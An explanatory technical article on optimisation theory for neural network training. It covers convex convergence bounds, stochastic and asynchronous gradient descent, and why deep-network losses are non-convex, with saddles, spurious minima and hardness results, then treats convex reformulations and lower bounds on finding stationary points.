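# Why deep neural network training is non-convex, and what can be guaranteed when it runs asynchronously across many machines

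## What does convexity guarantee in a learning problem?

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training searches for weights that make the network's errors on a collection of examples small, so it is a minimisation problem. The strongest mathematical results about minimisation hold for convex problems, which have a simple bowl-like geometry. Training a deep network, which stacks many layers of weights, is not a convex problem. Laboratories train deep networks anyway, often on thousands of chips at once. Some training systems also let each machine work at its own pace from slightly out-of-date weights, which takes training even further from the conditions that the textbook results assume. Knowing exactly what the convex theorems guarantee makes it easier to judge what is lost when the problem is non-convex and the weights are out of date.

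### Weights, loss and gradient

Start with a model much simpler than a network: predict the rent of a flat by multiplying its floor area and its number of rooms by one weight each and adding the results. Write the weights as a single vector x, the features of flat i as a_i and its true rent as b_i. The prediction is a_i·x, and the least-squares loss is the average squared error over all m flats:

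f(x) = (1/m) Σ (a_i·x − b_i)²

For yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email is spam, the usual choice is logistic regression. It codes the answer as b_i = +1 or −1 and replaces the squared error with log(1 + exp(−b_i a_i·x)). This loss is close to zero when the prediction is confident and right, and grows roughly in proportion to |a_i·x| when it is confident and wrong. Bubeck (2014), in *Convex Optimization*, lists both least squares and logistic regression among the convex problems that machine learning routinely solves.

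A model with a low loss on the training examples can still predict badly. In *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, Weissmann (2026) separates three questions: whether training finds the best weights, whether any weights of the chosen model could fit the truth, and whether the fitted model works on data it has not seen. Convexity helps with the first question, but it does not guarantee that a model trained on rents in one city will predict rents in another.

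The gradient ∇f(x) collects the slopes of the loss, one per weight, and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent therefore moves the other way, again and again:

x_{t+1} = x_t − η∇f(x_t)

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. In the rent problem, computing the exact gradient requires a pass through every flat in the data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead draws one example or a small batch at random and uses the gradient of the error on that sample. This estimate equals the true gradient on average, but any single estimate can be far off. The symbol σ² denotes a bound on the estimate's variance.

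### Convexity and stationary points

A loss is convex if, for any two weight vectors x and y and any λ between 0 and 1,

f((1−λ)x + λy) ≤ (1−λ)f(x) + λf(y).

The right-hand side is the straight line, or chord, that joins the two loss values, so a convex loss never rises above its chords. Least squares is convex because each squared error is a parabola in the prediction, the prediction is linear in the weights, and an average of convex functions is convex. The argument depends on that linearity, which is lost once a model multiplies layers of weights together.

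The payoff is that a convex loss has no false bottoms. Suppose x is a local minimum, meaning that no nearby point has a lower loss, and let y be any other point at all. For a small enough λ above zero the point (1−λ)x + λy lies near x, so, as Bubeck's proof runs,

f(x) ≤ f((1−λ)x + λy) ≤ (1−λ)f(x) + λf(y).

Subtract (1−λ)f(x) from both ends, divide by λ, and what remains is f(x) ≤ f(y). The local minimum is global.

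In practice an algorithm does not see minima. It sees gradients, and it stops moving when the gradient is zero. A point with zero gradient is a stationary point, and in general there are three kinds: a minimum, a maximum, or a saddle, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The function u² − v² has a saddle at the origin. Convexity settles this too. A differentiable convex loss lies above each of its tangents,

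f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x),

and if the gradient at x is zero, the inequality again reads f(y) ≥ f(x) for every y. So every stationary point of a convex loss is a global minimum. This is the remarkable part. The gradient is a purely local measurement, yet for a convex loss it yields a lower bound on the loss everywhere, including in regions the algorithm never visits.

Two further constants determine speed. A loss is L-smooth if its gradient cannot change faster than the weights move, times L:

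‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖.

Roughly, L caps the curvature. A loss is μ-strongly convex, for some μ > 0, if it curves upward by at least μ in every direction, or more exactly if

f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + (μ/2)‖y − x‖².

A strongly convex loss has exactly one minimum, but least squares need not be strongly convex. If the rent data listed floor area in both square metres and square feet, one weight could go up and the other come down by the right amount without changing any prediction. The loss would still be convex, but its minima would form a flat valley of equally good points, and μ would be zero.

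### How many steps one machine needs

For a convex, L-smooth loss whose minimum exists, gradient descent with η = 1/L satisfies

f(x_T) − f* ≤ LR²/(2T)

after T steps, where f* is the lowest possible loss and R is the distance from the starting weights to a minimum. The proof that Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, give rests on two facts. Smoothness ensures that a step of this size never raises the loss. Convexity ensures that each step cuts the squared distance to the minimum by at least 2η times the gap in loss that is left after the step. The squared distance begins at R² and cannot drop below zero, so all the gaps together sum to at most R²/(2η). The last gap is the smallest of the T, hence at most R²/(2ηT), and putting in η = 1/L gives the result.

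With L = 1 and R = 10, reaching an error of 0.01 takes at most 1 × 100/(2 × 0.01) = 5,000 steps, and reaching an error ten times smaller takes at most 50,000. Doubling the starting distance R raises the first bound from 5,000 steps to 20,000, but no starting point makes the method end up somewhere worse. The number of weights affects the bound only through L and R.

The guarantee holds only if the learning rate η is small enough. For f(x) = (L/2)x², each step multiplies x by 1 − ηL, so η = 1/L reaches the minimum in one step, while any η above 2/L overshoots by more each step and the loss grows without limit. Weissmann notes that the 1/T guarantee holds for every constant learning rate below 2/L, although the constant in the bound gets worse as the rate approaches 2/L.

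Strong convexity makes convergence geometric. Each step multiplies the squared distance to the minimum by at most 1 − μ/L, so after T steps it is at most (1 − μ/L)^T R². In the example above with μ = 0.01, about 850 steps are enough to reduce the squared distance to 0.02, which by smoothness guarantees a loss error of at most 0.01. Reducing the error by another factor of ten takes about 230 more steps, compared with 45,000 more under plain convexity.

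Noise slows everything down. For SGD with a constant learning rate on a convex loss, the bound in Garrigos and Gower's handbook is

expected error ≤ R²/(ηT) + 2ησ²,

provided η is at most a quarter of 1/L, where L must now cover the loss on each single example. The bound applies to the average of the weights along the way and to the average outcome over the random draws. Its first term fades with time. The second does not, because the noise keeps jostling the weights around the minimum, and only a smaller learning rate lowers that floor. Choosing η in proportion to 1/√T balances the two and gives an error of order 1/√T.

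With R = 10 and σ² = 1, SGD then takes 8 million steps at a learning rate of 0.0025 to reach an error of 0.01, compared with 5,000 steps using exact gradients. But an SGD step computes the gradient on one example instead of all of them. With a million flats in the data, the 5,000 exact steps need 5 billion single-example gradients while SGD needs only 8 million, which is why people accept the noise.

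A cleverer method could not improve much on SGD here. Tyurin (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Asynchronous Optimization Is Surprisingly Difficult*, gives the minimum number of noisy gradients needed to reach a target error ε on a convex loss as √L·R/√ε + σ²R²/ε², up to constant factors. The second term is a million in this example, so SGD's 8 million is of the right order. There is a substantial gap only in the first term, which is the number of steps needed without noise. Plain gradient descent may take 5,000 steps in that case, while accelerated methods, which carry momentum from one step to the next, take about 100 before constants.

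Strong convexity helps SGD as well. *Making Gradient Descent Optimal for Strongly Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Rakhlin, Shamir and Sridharan, 2011) proved that on smooth, strongly convex problems SGD reaches the optimal error of order 1/T after T steps, where earlier analyses had an extra factor of log T. But a bound that uses strong convexity may be better only when the target error is small. With μ = 0.01, the handbook's strongly convex bound gives about 18 million steps for an error of 0.01, compared with 8 million without using strong convexity. For an error of 0.001, it gives about 230 million steps, compared with 800 million.

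The handbook's bound depends on the variance of the gradient only at the minimum, which will matter for large networks. If some setting of the weights fits every example perfectly, each example's gradient is zero there and the noise term vanishes. SGD can then keep a constant learning rate, and the number of steps falls from 8 million to 40,000.

Even for convex losses, these guarantees require a minimum to exist. Logistic regression on perfectly separable data has none, because the loss keeps approaching zero as the weights grow, so R is undefined. Adding a small penalty on the squared size of the weights makes the loss strongly convex, which ensures that a minimum exists. Nobody knows R or f* before training, so the formulas are more useful for showing how the work grows with the required accuracy than for predicting when a particular run will finish.

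### Many workers, one set of weights

The simplest way to train on several machines is to give each worker (one machine, or one tightly connected group of chips) a copy of the weights and its own random examples. In synchronous training, every worker computes a gradient at the same weights, and a server averages the gradients, takes one step, and sends the new weights to all workers. This is still SGD, so the convex guarantees carry over unchanged. Averaging n independent gradients also divides the variance of the gradient estimate by n.

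The time per step changes. If worker i needs s_i seconds per gradient, each step takes as long as the largest s_i, and the faster workers sit idle until the slowest finishes. In *First Provably Optimal Asynchronous SGD for Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Data*, Maranjyan (2025) points out that this happens even in clusters of identical machines, because overheating and network faults slow some of them down. A data centre that adds newer chips to old ones also gains little if the new chips have to wait for the old. When the workers are people's phones, their speeds cannot be matched. To show how much capacity goes unused, Maranjyan cites the training of Meta's language model LLaMA-3, which achieved about 38–43% of its hardware's theoretical arithmetic rate. Waiting is only one cause of that shortfall, alongside hardware limits and the time spent moving data.

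Asynchronous training removes the wait. The server applies each gradient the moment it arrives and sends that worker the latest weights, and the worker starts again at once. The catch is that other workers may have changed the weights in the meantime. The number of updates made between the moment a worker reads the weights and the moment its gradient takes effect is the delay τ, also called staleness. The update becomes

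x_{k+1} = x_k − η g(x_{k−τ}),

where g is the noisy gradient. It describes the slope at a place the weights have since left. Maranjyan makes this the formal dividing line: an algorithm is synchronous if every gradient in an update comes from the current weights, and asynchronous if some may come from earlier ones.

Suppose workers A, B and C take 2, 5 and 9 seconds to compute a gradient, all draw from the same data, and sending takes no time. They all read the initial weights x_0 at time zero. The first nine seconds of asynchronous updating go as follows.

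| Second | Worker that finishes | Weights it had read | Weights on arrival | Delay τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | x_0 | x_0 | 0 |
| 4 | A | x_1 | x_1 | 0 |
| 5 | B | x_0 | x_2 | 2 |
| 6 | A | x_2 | x_3 | 1 |
| 8 | A | x_4 | x_4 | 0 |
| 9 | C | x_0 | x_5 | 5 |

Synchronous training makes one update in the same nine seconds. A is idle for seven of them and B for four, which together is 41% of the three workers' time. A run of 5,000 synchronous steps would take twelve and a half hours, or just under seven without C.

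Asynchrony's advantage here is smaller than the count of six updates to one suggests. The one synchronous update averages three fresh gradients, so it has a third of the noise. Worker A alone would have made four updates by second eight, all with zero delay. B and C add only two more gradients, one of them two updates old and the other five. Whether those two help or do harm depends on how far the weights have moved and how sharply the loss curves along the way. The slowest worker delivers the stalest gradient because the longer a gradient takes, the more updates the others make in the meantime. An algorithm may do better to shrink or discard stale gradients, or to wait a little, and in some settings the best amount of waiting can be determined precisely.

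### Whether, where and when

For a convex loss on one machine, the inequality f(x_T) − f* ≤ LR²/(2T) guarantees three things. The loss converges, because the gap f(x_T) − f* goes to zero as the number of steps T grows. Its limit is f*, the lowest loss that any weights can achieve. The inequality also bounds the number of steps needed to reach a given gap, which on one machine is enough to estimate the running time.

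Without convexity, training can converge to a bad point. On u² − v², gradient descent that starts at u = 1, v = 0 with a small learning rate converges to the saddle at the origin, even though a small change in v would let the loss fall further. When many machines run at different speeds, the number of updates also doesn't determine how long training takes. An asynchronous method can need more updates than a synchronous one and still finish earlier, or keep every machine busy and finish later. A theorem that asynchronous SGD converges on a deep network can therefore be correct without establishing whether the resulting network is any good or whether waiting for the slow machines would have been quicker.

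## Why is the loss of a deep network not convex?

A deep network is trained with the same convex error measures as simpler models, such as squared error, but its prediction is no longer linear in the weights. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and usually passes every result through a nonlinear function, most commonly the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). One such unit together with its incoming weights is called a neuron. The next layer multiplies the neurons' outputs by its own weights, so the prediction contains products of weights from different layers.

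### Multiplying two weights

The smallest example has two layers, one weight in each and no ReLU. The network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and training should make an input of 1 produce an output of 1. The squared error is

f(a, b) = (ab − 1)².

The loss is a parabola in a when b is fixed, but it is not convex in a and b together. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero loss, so a convex loss would also have to be zero at their midpoint. But the midpoint is (0, 0), where the loss is 1.

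The gradient is (2b(ab − 1), 2a(ab − 1)), which is zero at the origin. The matrix of second derivatives there has zeros on the diagonal and −2 off it, so its eigenvalues are +2 and −2. The loss therefore curves upward along the line a = −b and downward along a = b, so the origin is a saddle point. Away from the origin, the gradient is zero only where ab = 1, so every other stationary point is a global minimum.

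Gradient descent with a small learning rate reaches the saddle only if a + b starts at exactly zero. Each step multiplies a + b by 1 + 2η(1 − ab), which keeps a zero sum at zero but makes any other sum grow in magnitude near the saddle. A run from (0.5, −0.5) therefore ends at the saddle, while a run from (0.5, −0.49) ends close to (1, 1).

### Swapping and rescaling neurons

Now take two ReLU neurons and add their outputs:

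ReLU(w₁z) + ReLU(w₂z),

where z is the input. With weights (1, −1) the first neuron handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones, and the network computes the absolute value |z|. With weights (−1, 1) the neurons have traded places and the network still computes |z|. The midpoint of the two settings is (0, 0), and there the output is zero for every input. If the training examples are z = 1 and z = −1, each with target 1, the loss is 0 at both ends of the line and 1 in the middle. A quarter of the way along, the network outputs |z|/2 and the loss is 0.25. This is also why averaging two trained networks weight by weight can ruin both.

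The n neurons in a hidden layer (one between the input and the output) can be ordered in n! ways without changing the function the network computes, as long as each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. Ten neurons have 3,628,800 orderings, and two hidden layers of ten have about 13 trillion. Reordering the neurons at a minimum of the loss therefore gives another minimum. If a loss is convex, any average of two minima is also a minimum, so the network's loss cannot be convex unless all averages of these reordered copies are minima too.

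Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019), in *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles*, studied paths between such copies. They moved the incoming weights of two neurons together, retraining all the other parameters as they went, until the two neurons were identical. At that point the neurons' labels can be swapped without changing the loss, and retracing the path with the labels swapped leads to the other copy. If the starting point is a minimum, there must be a saddle somewhere on the path. The meeting point also lies on a plateau from which the layer can be reordered in every other way without changing the loss.

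ReLU networks also have a continuous symmetry. Because ReLU(λz) = λReLU(z) for any λ > 0, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by λ and dividing its outgoing weight by λ does not change the output, as Arjevani and Field note in *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*. The loss (ab − 1)² has the same symmetry. Both (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) are minima, but at their midpoint, (2.125, 2.125), the loss is about 12.4.

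Rescaling changes the curvature. At the minimum (a, 1/a), the sharpness, meaning the largest curvature, is 2(a² + 1/a²). It is 4 at (1, 1) and about 32 at (4, ¼), although both networks make identical predictions. *On the loss landscape of the linear neural network* (2026) raises this as a difficulty for theories that explain good predictions by the flatness of a minimum. Rescaling also causes difficulty for convergence theorems, because the curvature grows without limit along the valley ab = 1. No single smoothness constant L holds for all weights, so the rule η = 1/L makes sense only within a bounded region.

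None of this is necessarily harmful. Swapped and rescaled copies compute the same function, so it does not matter which one training finds, and there are always points near a saddle with lower loss. The harmful case is a spurious or bad local minimum, which is a local minimum whose loss is higher than the lowest possible loss. If gradient descent with small steps gets close enough to one, it will usually stay there.

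### Linear networks have no bad local minima

Multiplying layers together does not by itself create bad local minima. Deep linear networks multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row, with no ReLU in between. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) proved that with squared error, at any depth and any widths, the loss of these networks is non-convex, but every local minimum is global and every other stationary point is a saddle. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (Laurent and von Brecht, 2017) extended the result on local minima to any convex, differentiable error measure, provided that no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output layer.

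The idea behind their proof fits in the two-weight example. Write the loss as g(ab), with g convex and differentiable. At a local minimum both slopes are zero:

b·g′(ab) = 0 and a·g′(ab) = 0.

At a local minimum of g(ab), if either weight is nonzero, then g′(ab) = 0, and because g is convex, the product ab minimises it. If both weights are zero, changing b to a small enough nonzero value δ keeps the product at zero and the loss unchanged, so the new point is also a local minimum. Its slope in a is δ·g′(0), which must be zero, so g′(0) = 0 and the product is again optimal. For (ab − 1)², g′(0) is −2, so the origin cannot be a local minimum.

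The argument only works if the error measure is differentiable. Laurent and von Brecht constructed a convex error measure with a corner for which a two-layer linear network has a local minimum that is not global.

Depth makes the saddles flatter. With three weights the loss is (abc − 1)², and all its second derivatives are zero at the origin. Moving 0.1 from the origin in the best direction lowers the loss by about 0.01 with two weights but only about 0.0004 with three. Kawaguchi proved that deep linear networks with more than one hidden layer can have saddles like this, with no direction of negative curvature for an algorithm to follow.

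A deep linear network can only compute linear functions, and for squared error we can find the best one directly, without training in layers. These theorems are still useful because they separate the effect of multiplying weights from that of the nonlinearity.

### ReLU networks do have them

Suppose each of the two neurons in the absolute-value network also has a bias, a constant that it adds before applying the ReLU, and the output has a bias too. The training inputs are −1, 0 and 1, with targets 1, 0 and 1. If both neurons have incoming weights of 0 and biases of 1, the outgoing weights are 0, and the output bias is 2/3, then the network predicts 2/3 for every input. Its average squared error is 2/9, the lowest that any straight line can achieve on these three points.

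This is a local minimum. Both neurons are active on all three examples and stay active after any small change to the weights. While they are active, the network's predictions lie on a straight line, and no straight line has a loss below 2/9. But with different weights, the same network can compute |z| and reach a loss of zero.

Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, proved that bad local minima exist for almost any dataset. Their theorem covers networks with one output and one hidden layer of at least two neurons, trained with squared error. It assumes that the data points are distinct and that no linear model fits them perfectly. Under those conditions there are infinitely many bad local minima whose loss equals that of the best linear model. The activation function only needs one slope for positive inputs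 and a different one for negative inputs. Slopes of 1.001 and 1 are enough, so even a tiny nonlinearity creates bad local minima that linear networks don't have.

Liu (2021), in *Spurious Local Minima Are Common for Deep Neural Networks*, argues that optimisation from a sensible starting point seldom reaches these minima, because practical networks rarely have every neuron active on every example. Liu constructs others, for deep and convolutional networks, in which some neurons are inactive. The construction splits the data into groups and fits the best line to each group. A small change in the weights leaves every example assigned to the same line, so the fit is locally optimal, but splitting the data more finely often gives a lower loss. This shows that bad minima are more widespread, but it does not give the probability that training ends up in one.

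*Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) measured that probability in a simple setting. A target network sums the outputs of k ReLU neurons whose weights are perpendicular unit vectors. A second network of the same form learns to imitate it on inputs from a standard normal distribution, so a perfect solution exists. The loss is the expected squared error over that distribution, so a shortage of data cannot explain a failure to find that solution.

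Their proof relies on a computer. They ran gradient descent until it stopped, then used exact arithmetic to check that the gradient was tiny, that the loss curved upward in every direction and that the loss was clearly above zero. Bounds on the third derivatives then guarantee a true local minimum very close to the stopping point. They proved that bad local minima exist for every k from 6 to 20 when the learning network also has k neurons, and for k = 8 and every k from 10 to 19 when it has one extra neuron. The table gives the share of 1,000 random starts that ended at a verified bad minimum.

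| Neurons in the target | Same number in the learner | One extra | Two extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found | none found |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | none found |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none found |

These minima are bad in the technical sense, but not terrible solutions. At k = 6 the loss is about 0.025, compared with about 0.27 for the best linear prediction. Five of the six neurons nearly match their targets, and the sixth points roughly the wrong way. Other bad minima are worse. Arjevani and Field derived formulas for several families and found that as the network grows, the loss of some shrinks towards zero, while that of others approaches 1/2 − 1/π, or about 0.18. Training from standard random starting weights seemed more likely to end in the families whose loss shrinks.

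*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) explains why the wrong-way neurons do not turn around. The correctly aligned neurons adjust to offset the error, which cancels the gradient that would otherwise turn them. With 17 target neurons and 10,000 random starts, 13% of runs reached the global minimum with no extra neurons, 59% with one and 99.6% with two. The last figure is uncertain, because the paper's comparison of optimisers gives 77.5% for plain gradient descent with two extra neurons.

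One extra neuron removes the minima that have a single wrong-way neuron, but some minima with two or more survive. A few runs ended in these even with two extra neurons, so the empty column in Safran and Shamir's results does not mean that the landscape has no bad minima. A little extra width still helps a great deal here, and over-parameterisation, using more weights than the task requires, reappears in many of the positive theorems about training.

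### How hard training can be in the worst case

A cleverer algorithm cannot always get around these obstacles. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest (1988) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights let a particular three-neuron network fit a given training set. Each neuron in the network outputs yes or no depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the instance's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

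ReLU networks are no easier to train. *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (2021) calls it particularly surprising that even a single ReLU neuron, which is almost a linear model, is hard to train. That result applies when the number of input features is unrestricted. But Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, proved that training a two-layer ReLU network is NP-hard even with two input features.

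With two outputs the problem is probably harder still. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022) proved in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* that fitting a two-layer ReLU network exactly is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. That decision problem defines the complexity class ∃ℝ, short for the existential theory of the reals, which contains NP and is widely believed to be larger. An earlier proof, *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021), relied on specially designed connections between neurons, whereas the 2022 proof needs only a fully connected network with two inputs and two outputs. In this construction, the slopes of the network's linear pieces represent the unknown numbers, and the placement of the data points forces relations such as X + Y = Z and XY = 1. Some of the resulting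 datasets consist of whole numbers but require irrational weights for an exact fit.

These theorems are about finding the exact optimum on the worst possible dataset, whereas a practitioner usually wants weights that are good enough for one particular dataset. Bertschinger and colleagues point out that their result leaves room for good heuristics, such as gradient descent, and possibly for easier approximate training. Their result also depends on the network having few enough neurons, because a network with more hidden neurons than training examples can always fit the data exactly if no two examples contradict each other. The theorem is about training error, so it has no direct implications for how hard it is to learn to predict new data.

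Training can also be hard in the worst case without bad local minima. A parity function indicates whether a fixed but unknown subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. ReLU networks of modest size can represent every parity function, but gradient descent on the expected loss cannot learn all of them in a polynomial number of steps. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) studied networks that replace the deep linear network's chain of matrices with a tree of maps that can multiply their inputs together. These tree networks can also represent parity and are just as hard to train in the worst case. Yet they proved, and checked in the proof assistant Lean, that if such a network can represent the target exactly, every local minimum that uses the smallest possible weights for its function is global.

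They suggest that the difficulty comes from flat saddles instead. For the parity of n bits, they identify a half-learned saddle near which the loss falls no faster than a constant times the distance from the saddle raised to the power n/2 + 1. With 32 bits, moving 0.1 away lowers the loss by at most a constant times 10⁻¹⁷. A descending path exists, but a gradient method might take impractically long to follow it. So a proof that a network has no bad local minima does not ensure that training finishes in a reasonable time.

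### A convex problem with the same optimum

However, *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) presents a convex problem whose solution gives the best possible weights for a two-layer ReLU network. It starts from the fact that a ReLU neuron is linear once we know which training examples activate it.

Return to the absolute-value network without biases and its two examples, z = 1 and z = −1. A neuron with a positive incoming weight responds only to the example at 1, and a neuron with a negative weight only to the example at −1. Give each of these activation patterns a variable of its own, p ≥ 0 for the first and q ≤ 0 for the second. The predictions are p at z = 1 and −q at z = −1, and the loss is

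((p − 1)² + (−q − 1)²)/2,

which is convex. The settings (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which made the original loss non-convex, both turn into p = 1, q = −1. Swapping two neurons has no effect because each variable belongs to a pattern instead of a position in the layer. Rescaling has no effect either, because each variable stores the product of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights.

The full version has two weight vectors for every activation pattern that is possible on the data, one for neurons with positive outgoing weights and one for neurons with negative ones. It also needs weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Rescaling each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights to balance them minimizes this penalty and leaves a convex penalty on the length of the combined vector. Pilanci and Ergen proved that the convex problem and the original one have the same optimal value if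 the network has enough neurons. The number needed depends on the data but is at most one more than the number of training examples.

The price is size. For m examples whose features have rank r (the number of features, if none is redundant), the number of patterns can be as large as

2 × [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, r−1)],

where C(m−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m − 1. With 1,000 examples and two features, that gives up to 2,000 patterns and 8,000 variables, which is manageable. With ten features it gives about 5 × 10²¹ patterns and 10²³ variables. The work is polynomial in the number of examples if the rank is fixed, but exponential in the rank, and Pilanci and Ergen note that no method can avoid this unless P = NP. Their result does not contradict Froese and Hertrich's hardness proof for two features, because it requires enough neurons and the hardness proof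 allows networks with too few.

In practice, people sample some of the patterns and solve the smaller problem. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) does this, citing a proof that the sampled problem has the same optimum as the full one under mild conditions. Pilanci and Ergen report that sampling often beat ordinary gradient training in their experiments. Researchers have since found convex equivalents for deeper networks, according to *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025). Deep linear networks also have an exact convex equivalent, but *Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting* (2026) describes its value as mainly structural, since standard regression already finds the best predictor.

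Ordinary training is still non-convex. The convex problem has different variables, usually far more of them, and its guarantee holds only for an algorithm that works on those variables. SGD works on the network's own weights, where the loss still has equivalent solutions with neurons swapped, saddle points and, in some cases, bad local minima.

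## What can be proved about training a non-convex loss on one machine?

Finding the lowest point of an arbitrary smooth loss is infeasible when there are many weights. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (2017) recounts Nemirovski and Yudin's classical result that, for L-smooth losses with d weights, the computation needed in the worst case to get within ε of the lowest loss grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^d. With ten weights and ε = 0.01, (1/ε)^d is already 10²⁰. Theorists therefore usually aim for an ε-stationary point, where the expected squared gradient norm is at most ε. SGD reaches one in a number of steps that does not depend on the number of weights.

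### A bound on the average gradient

For an L-smooth loss, the gradient at x predicts the loss at any other point y with a limited error:

f(y) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + (L/2)‖y − x‖².

Let y be the next point that SGD visits, x_{t+1} = x_t − ηg_t, where g_t is the noisy gradient. Then

f(x_{t+1}) ≤ f(x_t) − η∇f(x_t)·g_t + (Lη²/2)‖g_t‖².

Now take the average over the random draw of the example. Since g_t equals the true gradient on average, the middle term becomes −η‖∇f(x_t)‖². The average of ‖g_t‖² is at most ‖∇f(x_t)‖² + σ². If η is at most 1/L, the last term cancels no more than half of the decrease, apart from the noise. Writing E for the expected value,

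E f(x_{t+1}) ≤ E f(x_t) − (η/2) E‖∇f(x_t)‖² + Lη²σ²/2.

So a large gradient forces the loss down. But the loss cannot fall by more than the initial gap Δ in total, so the gradient cannot stay large for long. Adding up T steps and rearranging gives

(1/T) Σ E‖∇f(x_t)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + Lησ².

More steps shrink the first term, but only a smaller learning rate shrinks the second. Choosing η as the smaller of 1/L and ε/(2Lσ²) keeps the second term below ε/2, and T = 4Δ/(ηε) steps bring the first down to ε/2. Up to constant factors, the number of steps is

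LΔ/ε + σ²LΔ/ε².

With L = Δ = σ² = 1 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 100 + 10,000 steps. The constants in the proof raise the total to 80,000, at a learning rate of 0.005. With exact gradients, 200 steps would be enough. Averaging the gradients of 100 examples at each step divides σ² by 100, which reduces the formula to 100 + 100. Larger batches reduce the second term further but leave the first at 100.

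Ghadimi and Lan (2013) proved this guarantee in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, and knew of no earlier method of the same type that could handle non-convex losses. The proof requires only that the loss is smooth and bounded below, and that the gradient estimates have bounded variance and are correct on average at the current weights. A delayed gradient breaks the last condition, so the asynchronous proofs need an extra argument.

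The bound applies to the squared gradient averaged over the whole run. Ghadimi and Lan therefore stop at a randomly chosen step, where the expected squared gradient equals that average. The best step is at least as good, but finding it requires estimating the gradient at every step from noisy samples. The last step could be much worse. An average of 0.01 over 80,000 steps allows 800 steps with a squared gradient of 1, and the last step could be one of them. The theorem does not cover weights from the end of training, which practitioners normally keep.

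In a single run, the squared gradient at the random stopping point can also exceed the bound, but it is at most twice the bound with probability at least one half. The chance that eight independent runs all exceed twice the bound is therefore at most 1 in 256. Ghadimi and Lan suggest making several such runs, estimating the gradient at each stopping point from fresh samples, and keeping the point with the smallest estimated gradient.

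### No algorithm does better in the worst case

Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, proved that SGD's worst-case rate is the best possible for algorithms that learn about the loss through noisy gradients. For any such algorithm, there are L-smooth losses on which it needs at least a constant times σ²LΔ/ε² noisy gradients. (They bound the gradient norm instead of its square, so the same rate appears in their paper as ε⁻⁴.) Momentum and adaptive learning rates therefore cannot improve the worst-case rate without further assumptions. The bound holds even if the algorithm also knows the exact loss at every point it visits.

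The hard example is a loss whose weights form a chain. At the start, the gradient is nonzero only for the first weight. Once the algorithm has moved that weight far enough, the gradient becomes nonzero for the second, and so on, and the gradient stays large until the algorithm has moved every weight. The chain can have about LΔ/ε weights. Noise makes each new weight harder to find, because most gradient estimates show a zero for it. A small fraction of them, about ε/σ², show a greatly magnified value, so the estimate is still right on average. In the numerical example above, the chain has about 100 weights and each takes about 100 gradient estimates to find, so the algorithm needs about 10,000 estimates in total.

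Noise multiplies the number of gradients the search needs when the loss is non-convex, but only adds to it when the loss is convex. In the convex case, the smallest possible number of gradients for reaching an ε-stationary point is about √(LΔ/ε) + σ²/ε, ignoring logarithms, or 10 + 100 in the same example.

Stronger assumptions allow faster methods. Suppose that the gradient on each example also changes smoothly, at least in a mean-square sense, and that the algorithm can compute the gradient on the same example at two points. Then variance-reduction methods can use the difference between those two gradients to cancel much of the noise, and they need about 1/ε^1.5 gradients, or 1,000 here. Arjevani and colleagues proved that this rate is also optimal. Stronger assumptions help less when the gradients are exact. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues,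 2017) showed that deterministic methods then need on the order of ε^(−4/5) steps, or about 40, even if the loss is arbitrarily smooth, compared with 1/ε, or 100, for a loss that is merely L-smooth.

The hard losses have roughly a million dimensions in this example, before constants, but modern networks have far more weights than that, so the dimension gives little reason to expect faster training. A better reason is that a chain of hidden weights looks nothing like the loss of a network on real data. The lower bound does not rule out faster training on losses with a more favourable structure.

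### What a small gradient leaves open

Gradient descent on (ab − 1)² from (0.5, −0.5) ends at a saddle and satisfies the guarantee. The two-neuron network that predicts 2/3 for every input also satisfies it, although with other weights it could compute |z| exactly. An ε-stationary point need not be close to a stationary point worth finding. For the three-layer loss (abc − 1)², setting all three weights to 0.15 gives a squared gradient norm of about 0.006, which meets a threshold of 0.01. The loss there is 0.993, compared with 1 at the origin and 0 at the minimum.

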